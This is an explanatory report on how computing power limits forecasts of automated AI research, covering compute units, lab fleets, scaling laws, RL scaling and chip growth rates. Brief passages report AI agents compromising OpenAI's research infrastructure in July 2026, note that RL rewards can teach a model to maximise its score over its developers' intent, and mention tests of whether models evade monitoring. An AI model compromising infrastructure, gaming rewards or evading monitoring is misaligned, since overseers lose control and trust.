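# Limits to computing power and the arrival of automated AI research

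## What does computing power have to do with when AI could do AI research?

AI systems get better when companies train them with more computing power ("compute") and when researchers find methods that get more out of the compute they have. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020, came mostly from extra compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2 largely babbled, while GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code.

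Many forecasters therefore extend the growth of compute into the future and ask when AI systems will be able to do AI research. Interest in that date goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Builds AI*). In the modern version of his idea, AI systems that do AI research produce systems that are better at it, and progress speeds up. Whether such a loop could start soon, and how fast it could run, depends partly on chips, which require factories, electricity and a great deal of money.

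### The units

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word article is roughly 4,000 tokens. During training, the model repeatedly guesses the next token, and an automatic procedure adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to improve its guesses. All of this is done by multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and each multiplication or addition is a FLOP (short for "floating-point operation").

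FLOP measures a total amount of arithmetic, such as all the arithmetic that went into training a model, while FLOP/s measures speed. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for numbers in a coarse 8-bit format, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. At full speed, one H100 would do about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in a day.

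Companies use many kinds of chips, so measuring their combined computing power requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents, or H100e, calculated by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100e by January 2026.

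The H100e is based on specification sheets, and real chips run well below their rated speeds. To estimate the cost of training some Chinese models, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that the chips ran at only 15 to 35% of rated speed during ordinary training. Those chips were H800s, which each count as one H100e because they match the H100's peak speed, but do somewhat less in practice because they move data more slowly from memory and between chips.

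The last unit is the order of magnitude, or OOM, which means a factor of ten. OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is a 17-fold rise, or a little over one order of magnitude.

### Training, experiments and inference

Denain and Wu think the usual division of AI compute into training a model and running it (inference) leaves out most of what happens in research, and their figures support this. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai,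 final runs took about 23% and 12% of research spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

Inference is the other big expense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for serving its users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to have devoted a larger share to research. Epoch AI estimates that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

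A lab that wants to hand its research over to AI first needs computing power to train a model good enough to do the work. It then needs computing power to run many copies of that model, which is called inference. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each writing about ten words a second. The experiments those copies propose will need chips too, because most ideas in AI research can only be tested by training a model with them.

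An automated lab must divide its chips between running AI researchers and testing their ideas, whereas human researchers need no chips to think. A lab could therefore have an enormous number of AI researchers but very little computing power left for their experiments. How serious this shortage would be is one of the main disagreements in the subject.

### From assistance to full automation

"Automating AI research" has broad and narrow meanings. Toner and Beers's report from a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applies "automated AI R&D" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. In the narrower sense that matters for an intelligence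 explosion, automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of human AI researchers with little or no human help.

Partial assistance is the lowest degree of automation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks a leading lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 2 the AI "assists", and a person still directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4 the AI "leads", finishing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5 the AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A lab can have 4s for some tasks and 1s for others, and roughly this mix is likely for a while.

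The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defined an "Automated Coder" as a system that could replace a project's entire coding staff. In its mid-2026 update, the group now asks whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Such a company would still need people to choose which questions are worth asking, pick the experiments and make sense of surprising results. The group calls skill at this "research taste".

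Fully automating AI research requires research taste as well as coding ability. The AI Futures Project uses the term "Superhuman AI Researcher" for a system that has both and makes every human researcher at its company obsolete. Forethought's equivalent is a system that can replace any remote research worker at the companies advancing AI.

As of late 2026, AI is between assistance and automated coding. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents make progress on research tasks whose success is easy to check, but fall short on research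 without a fixed target.

Figures on how much AI companies use AI can overstate the gain in productivity. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents for every day of human work, but this measures how long the agents run, not how much they get done. A person had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a human four to eight hours. At Anthropic, Claude writes over 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers there produce about eight times as many lines of code as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The median researcher in an internal poll guessed that the gain was about fourfold, and such guesses may well be too high too.

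OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, and OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its target and still be some way from full automation. Comparing forecasts requires checking which level of automation each date refers to.

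### Two ways for compute to bind

Limited compute could delay the first model capable of automating AI research, because training it might take more compute than any company can get for years. The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to slow if chip production, investment or energy cannot keep up with the trend. But nobody knows how much compute the first such model would need. Epoch AI points out that compute is only a rough proxy for ability, and that any estimate of how much would match the world's best AI researchers has to rely on "vibes".

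A chip shortage would not necessarily stop AI progress, because methods improve too. Forecasters combine the two into "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance a method gets from a given amount of compute. Forethought roughly estimates that this efficiency doubles every six months. Suppose, for illustration, that the first model able to do AI research needs 16 times the effective compute of today's best model. With a fixed stock of chips, that would take four doublings of efficiency, or two years. If the lab's stock of chips also doubled every six months, effective compute would double every three months, and the wait would be one year. Freezing the stock would therefore delay the model by a year. The real delay would probably be longer, since developing new methods requires experiments, and experiments need chips.

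Compute could also limit how much research AI does once it can do the work. Chan and colleagues note that copies can run in parallel only if there is enough compute for them, and the first ones could each need a lot. Forethought considers a case in which an AI needs thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Even copies that needed less compute would still compete for what is available to run experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model, further improvements in automated coding matter less and less because compute for experiments runs short. OpenAI already calls compute a "gating factor" and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

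Forethought sees more room for acceleration. If automated researchers keep finding ways to run experiments and training with less computing power, the same chips can do more research each month, and progress might accelerate without new hardware. Forethought considers the limited number of experiments a serious obstacle, but one with plausible ways around it.

Two limits, one on when a capable model arrives and one on how much it can do with the available chips, can move in opposite directions. If the model comes late because good ideas were slow to arrive while factories kept shipping chips, it starts work with a much larger stock of chips than an early model would have had, so computing power limits it less. If it comes late because the factories fell behind, it doesn't get that larger stock.

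### Physics, bottlenecks and choices

How seriously to take a limit depends on what it would take to remove it. Some limits come from physics, such as the speed of light for signals inside a data centre, and no amount of spending can remove them. Forethought expects physical limits to eventually slow even a runaway improvement in software, but it is very unsure how far those limits lie above the level of the first automated researchers, so they may be too high to matter.

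Most of the limits that people worry about this decade are bottlenecks that money and time can ease. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for some 1.5 million American homes by Epoch AI's comparison. That increase required new chips, data centers and power supplies. Time matters as much as money. If a chip factory takes five years to build, that delay is effectively a fixed limit for someone forecasting 2028, but it hardly matters to someone forecasting 2040.

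Choices can also limit how much computing power goes into AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and could have committed less. Governments could restrict training, and companies could agree to hold back. In June 2026, Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause in AI development, Fortune reported. The distinction between a choice and a bottleneck isn't always clear, since a power line can be delayed by the wait for a transformer or for a permit.

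Voluntary limits on one use of computing power can also leave total use almost unchanged, because the chips move to other work. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put tighter security rules on Astra, its most capable model line. Over the following week the computing power used for Astra-class work fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed hardly changed.

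Forecasts differ in how they treat deliberate choices to slow down. The AI Futures Project said in its mid-2026 update that its dates are based on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. They account for slow factories and limited power supplies, but not for the possibility that a government or company decides to slow down.

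## How far can scaling laws be trusted beyond the data?

A forecaster who projects the growth of compute must also estimate how the extra compute will affect AI capabilities. More training compute makes a language model better at predicting text. Models that predict text better tend to score higher on tests, and a model with very high test scores might be able to do research. Researchers have a fitted formula for the first step, from compute to prediction. For the later steps they rely mostly on trend lines, and they have hardly any trend lines for research ability.

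### From compute to prediction error

The usual measure of how badly a model predicts text is its "loss". It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a sample of text, flipping the sign, and averaging the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from work done at OpenAI. They found that a language model's loss fell along smooth curves as they increased its size, training text or compute, and some of the curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 11%.

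They also used the curves to advise on how to spend a computing budget, but their advice was wrong. For ten times more compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more text. GPT-3, also from 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. It beat DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times larger and had used about the same compute. Part of the disagreement arose because the 2020 paper left some parameters out of its count. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Hoffmann's advice holds under a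 range of deliberate changes to the analysis.

Hoffmann's formula for the loss L is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the "reducible" loss: one shrinks as the model grows and the other as the text grows. Training compute is roughly 6ND. For each token, each parameter costs about two FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its guess, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it.

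The constants Hoffmann's team published were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colors in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20, and Chinchilla itself was trained on about 20. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the error arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding in the published paper made the fit even worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

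Chinchilla, for example, used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its model term is 0.081 and its text term is 0.075, so the reducible loss is about 0.157 and the total loss is 1.974. If compute grows tenfold and the increase is split evenly, the model and the text each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The terms then shrink to 0.055 and 0.049, and the reducible loss falls to 0.104, or 66% of its original value.

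Ten times more compute therefore removes about a third of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times more compute. The tenfold increase lowers the total loss by less than 3%, from 1.974 to 1.921. Perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss, expresses the model's average uncertainty as a choice among equally likely tokens. It falls from about 7.2 tokens to 6.8.

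It is hard to tell from these numbers alone whether that is a lot. Most of the loss comes from the unpredictable part of the text, and a small drop in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

### How well the curves have predicted

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes the best-known successful extrapolation of a scaling law. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from a curve fitted to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Few formulas in economics or the other social sciences could extrapolate that far.

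But OpenAI had trained the small models in the same way as the large one. A scaling law's constants depend on the training method and the training text, and labs keep changing both. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than a frontier lab's, so the proportions may be different there.

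Anthropic's recent disclosure supports the same conclusion. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates had been much higher. An analyst who knew the scaling law perfectly would still have gone wrong by overestimating the compute and missing the improvements in method.

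Formulas with different curve shapes can agree on small runs and disagree badly on large ones. At around 10^19 FLOP, the corrected Hoffmann formula gives a 13% drop in loss for ten times more compute, close to the 11% in the 2020 paper. At Chinchilla's scale it gives less than 3%, while the 2020 curve, which has no floor, still gives 11%. The results are also sensitive to the constants used in a formula. For a model of Chinchilla's size, Hoffmann's original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones give 1.97, a gap as large as the benefit of ten times more compute at that scale.

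*Skaling* (2026) tests extrapolation more systematically. On one large collection of training runs, Hoffmann's formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. When fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, its error far outside the fitted range was about six times that of the newer formula the paper proposes. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that ordinary choices about which runs to include and how to fit the curve can change the conclusion. It also found that many papers leave out details a reader would need to check the results.

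Extrapolating the trend in models' loss over time is riskier than extrapolating a scaling law. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the recent rate of decline by a factor of seven.

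The cause of the bend is still disputed. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the default explanation should be a mundane one: OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and used two years of saved-up research and chips at once. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is broadly consistent with this. Pachocki mostly credits long-term investments in research and compute, and AI's own contribution less, though he says AI has made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. If gw is right, part of the acceleration is catching up, and that part should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

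### From prediction error to test scores

No comparable law connects loss to what a model can do. The GPT-4 report came closest to one, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecast worked well for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones. The report also said that some abilities were still hard to predict.

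Forecasters who want a single measure of AI ability often use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Among models without this kind of reasoning, Epoch AI found a rise of only 6 points a year. The statistical model behind the index sets the size of a point, so ten points near the top may not represent the same increase in ability as ten points near the bottom.

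A straight line fits the ECI well since late 2024, but lines fitted to older data underestimated later progress. Epoch AI compared several possible curves on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models.

With the same reasoning models, loss stopped predicting test scores. Kaplan, by now Anthropic's chief science officer, illustrated this with OpenAI's numbers in December 2026. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

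Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Still, 19 models is a small sample, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models.

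A model's loss still tracks its ability, but lower loss seems to account for only about half of recent progress. The rest comes from what labs do to a model after it has learned to predict text.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Most of that later work is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. RL began as a small addition to pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours of RL, 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also puts the growth in RL compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold.

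Khatri and colleagues set out to find a scaling law for RL, and spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on it. They mostly trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps they gave it 1,000 problems that it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share it got right. The results fit an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

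Here C is the compute spent on RL, R is the success rate and R₀ is its starting value. A is the ceiling on the success rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate climbs. If B were 1, a lab would get half of the possible gain at C_mid, 91% with ten times that compute, and 99% with a hundred times.

When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, the model's performance was close to the prediction. Extending the curve from 16,000 to 45,000 chip-hours for a much larger model also worked well. These extrapolations were by a factor of two or three, compared with ten thousand for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. The curve also applies to only one model, one set of training problems and one kind of test. Labs can use it to choose between training methods, but it doesn't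 predict how good the next generation of models will be at research.

The ceiling varied by method. Changing the numerical precision of one part of the calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while several popular techniques only made the model reach its ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a lab that relied on short runs alone would have picked the wrong method.

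A model can also improve by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, with no further training. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed its score on a mathematics competition rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, whether that compute was used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning time. Each further gain of the same size therefore required about ten times as much compute as the one before.

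In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes of the charts and concluded that RL must be scaled up by about twice as many orders of magnitude as reasoning time for the same gain. Where 100 times more reasoning is enough, a lab would need 10,000 times more RL. He thought labs had made early gains with little extra compute because RL started from such a small base. In R1-Zero, for example, RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Raising that tenfold would increase total training compute by only a third. Raising it tenfold again would more than triple the total, and each further tenfold increase would multiply the total by nearly ten. Longer reasoning can produce the same gain without this extra training, but the lab then needs more compute every time it uses the model, including for every hour that an automated AI researcher works.

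Ord's slopes come from early models and a single kind of test, and they hold the method fixed, while labs keep changing theirs. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, better methods raised the ceiling, and a stronger starting model helped even more. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover their work, notes that the larger model matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Ivanov's figures also suggest that gains at a fixed loss continued at least until July 2026. These findings don't refute Ord on the returns to compute alone, since an S-shaped curve with a ceiling is, if anything, less favorable than a straight line. But they do mean that labs have so far found ways to raise the curve before gains along it ran out.

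### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures because he wanted labs to use them to pace AI development. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet some concrete milestone. On OpenAI's scale, which measures loss (the logarithm of perplexity), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Models at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

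He favors the measure because it has outlasted the benchmarks. A test that was hard for GPT-3 was easy for GPT-4, whereas prediction error remains meaningful for both. But he acknowledges that labs use different text and split it into tokens differently, that reasoning improves a model without lowering its perplexity, and that nobody knows where the floor is. Near the floor, small reductions in loss might correspond to large gains in ability. In the Chinchilla example, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

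thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that by this measure OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Those were years of obvious progress, mostly from RL and reasoning. On the other hand, comparison between companies has turned out to be possible at least once. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same tokens, and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

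Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve, but thought a limit based on loss would miss too much. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. He thought loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. He also worried that developers could game the limit. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A lab that had reached its limit on pretraining would also have a strong incentive to put more into RL, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted.

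Faisal reports that Kaplan would combine a score of the finished model's abilities, such as the ECI, with direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also put outside auditors inside the labs. This seems right, at least for measurement. Ivanov's result suggests that a cap on perplexity alone would at most halve the pace of progress, if public-weight models are representative. Halving it might still be worthwhile, as he says.

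The exchange matters for forecasting because both men run research at leading labs and have seen the internal data. Neither offered a formula for predicting abilities from loss. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

### From test scores to research ability

The last step is the weakest because benchmarks favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they hardly test research taste. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on benchmarks have overestimated what AI does in practice. He cites internal OpenAI figures on the length of real tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had suggested. Five months of data from one company are weak evidence of the long-term growth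 rate, but unlike a higher ECI score, they are evidence about actual research work.

Pachocki worries about the opposite error, that extrapolation will miss a sudden jump in progress. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a new model suddenly began to solve one after another. He thinks a similar burst could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027. Deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, which might slow such a burst, but its researchers have also repeatedly missed simple ideas for years. A trend line through earlier results would have given little warning of the jump in mathematics, and the same may be true in AI research.

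## How fast is the computing power used for AI growing?

Compute is easier to measure than research ability, and forecasters have many years of data on it, but the main published growth rates still range from about 2.5 to 5 times a year. Over four years, the lower rate multiplies a quantity by 39 and the higher one by 625, so a forecaster who picks the wrong rate can be off by more than a factor of ten. The rates differ mostly because they measure different things.

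### The main growth rates

The compute used to train a single leading language model has grown fastest. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts the growth at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times. At that rate, compute doubles about every five months. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25 in 2023, and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26 in 2025.

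The total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some sign that growth has slowed further, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no sales of it by the end of its July quarter. An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year covers the period since 2022, so it averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

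The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Colossus 1, in Memphis, held the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100e, and its neighbor Colossus 2 now holds it with about 1.5 million. This rate reflects how much a company is willing and able to build in one place, and it is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Growth is also uneven. No site is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but Meta's Hyperion could reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, which would put the record back on trend.

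OpenAI's whole fleet, spread over many sites, has grown about fourfold a year.

### Chips sold and chips in use

Chip sales are a flow, the amount added in a given period. The world's stock of computing power is everything sold so far that still works. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations were only 2.7 times those of 2024. By the end of that year companies had sold about 20 million H100e in total. (The earlier figure of more than 15 million lacked most of the year's last quarter.)

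The world's total AI computing power can grow faster than the amount added each year because the total started small. If the total tripled in 2025, two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. The table starts from there and assumes that yearly additions grow by a factor of 2.5 each year for three years, then stay constant. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it ignores chips that wear out.

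| Year | Added (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (estimate) | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| Year 1 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| Year 2 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |
| Year 3 | 208 | 345 | 2.5× |
| Year 4, additions flat | 208 | 553 | 1.6× |
| Year 5, additions flat | 208 | 762 | 1.4× |

The growth rate of the total stock of computing power falls toward the growth rate of annual additions. Once annual additions stop growing, the stock still rises by 60% in the first year and 38% in the second. A leveling off in chip sales therefore doesn't mean that the computing power available to labs has leveled off.

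Sold chips also take time to install. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Faster growth widens the gap between chips sold and chips running, because more of the stock is new.

### Why one training run can outgrow the world's chips

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips times their speed times how long they run, not counting idle time. A run can therefore grow faster than the world's stock of chips by using a larger share of those chips or by lasting longer.

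The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown faster than the supply of chips, and much of the difference comes from runs lasting longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the speed of the hardware used for these runs, in FLOP/s, was growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, hardly faster than the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips, which was growing by a factor of 2.3. Runs can't keep outgrowing the chip supply indefinitely, whether by using a larger share of it or by lasting longer. No run can use more than all the chips there are, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense.

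A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's if the lab rents a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew more than fourfold while the world's tripled. OpenAI could sustain that growth for some time without any speed-up in chip production, but only if other users' share of the chips shrank.

### More chips, better chips, longer runs

The factors behind the growth multiply, so their shares of it have to be calculated using logarithms. If one factor doubles and another quadruples, the total grows eightfold, which is three doublings. The first factor contributes one of the three, or a third of the growth.

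On this measure, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and more and better chips account for the rest. Comparing two Nvidia chips gives a rough split between better chips and more chips. The B200, which went on sale in late 2024, counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the first H100s had sold a little over two years earlier, so computing power per chip grew about 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2018. Taking 4.5 as the total, better chips supplied a little over a quarter of the growth and larger numbers of chips about 40%.

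These shares are rough estimates. Training time has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which accounts for only about a fifth of the total growth of 5 times a year. Labs may also have learned to keep their chips busier. Epoch AI found a slight improvement, about 1.1 times a year, but left this factor out because only 22 models had usable data.

Better chips have made computing cheaper as well. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Almost all of that gain came after mid-2024, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

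### What each lab has

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five American labs can use, whether they own the chips or rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies with enormous numbers of chips, but share them with advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range, end of 2025 |
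|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

The sum of the central estimates for the five grew about 4.2-fold in 2025. OpenAI probably led, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that Google DeepMind could easily have led instead.

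The estimate for OpenAI rests on unusually good evidence, because the company disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's researchers assume that OpenAI rents roughly the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and they divide the power capacity by what each kind of server draws. An H100 needs about 1,275 watts of server power, while a GB200, a Blackwell chip that counts as about 2.5 H100e, needs about 1,833. On these assumptions, OpenAI got roughly 515,000 H100e from each gigawatt in 2023 and 917,000 in 2025, so its computing power could quadruple each year while its power capacity tripled.

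A second method estimates OpenAI's computing power from its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going price of a chip-hour. It gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the table's 1.74 million, but 506,000 for the end of 2024, well above the table's 384,000. By this method, OpenAI's computing power grew a bit over threefold in 2025, whereas the table implies four-and-a-half-fold growth. The growth rate is therefore uncertain even for OpenAI, the best-documented lab.

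The main source on Anthropic's computing power is a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of its own. However, Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips could explain the difference, as could a fleet that grew mostly late in the year. Two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents on their own, so a total above a million is plausible.

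For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to determine how much of the parent company's fleet the lab gets. Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind gets a little under half of Google's running chips, with a range of 32% to 67%, and that Meta's lab gets about half of Meta's. Epoch AI's documentation calls the 2024 range for DeepMind "a fairly unprincipled guess". SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent has disclosed chip counts.

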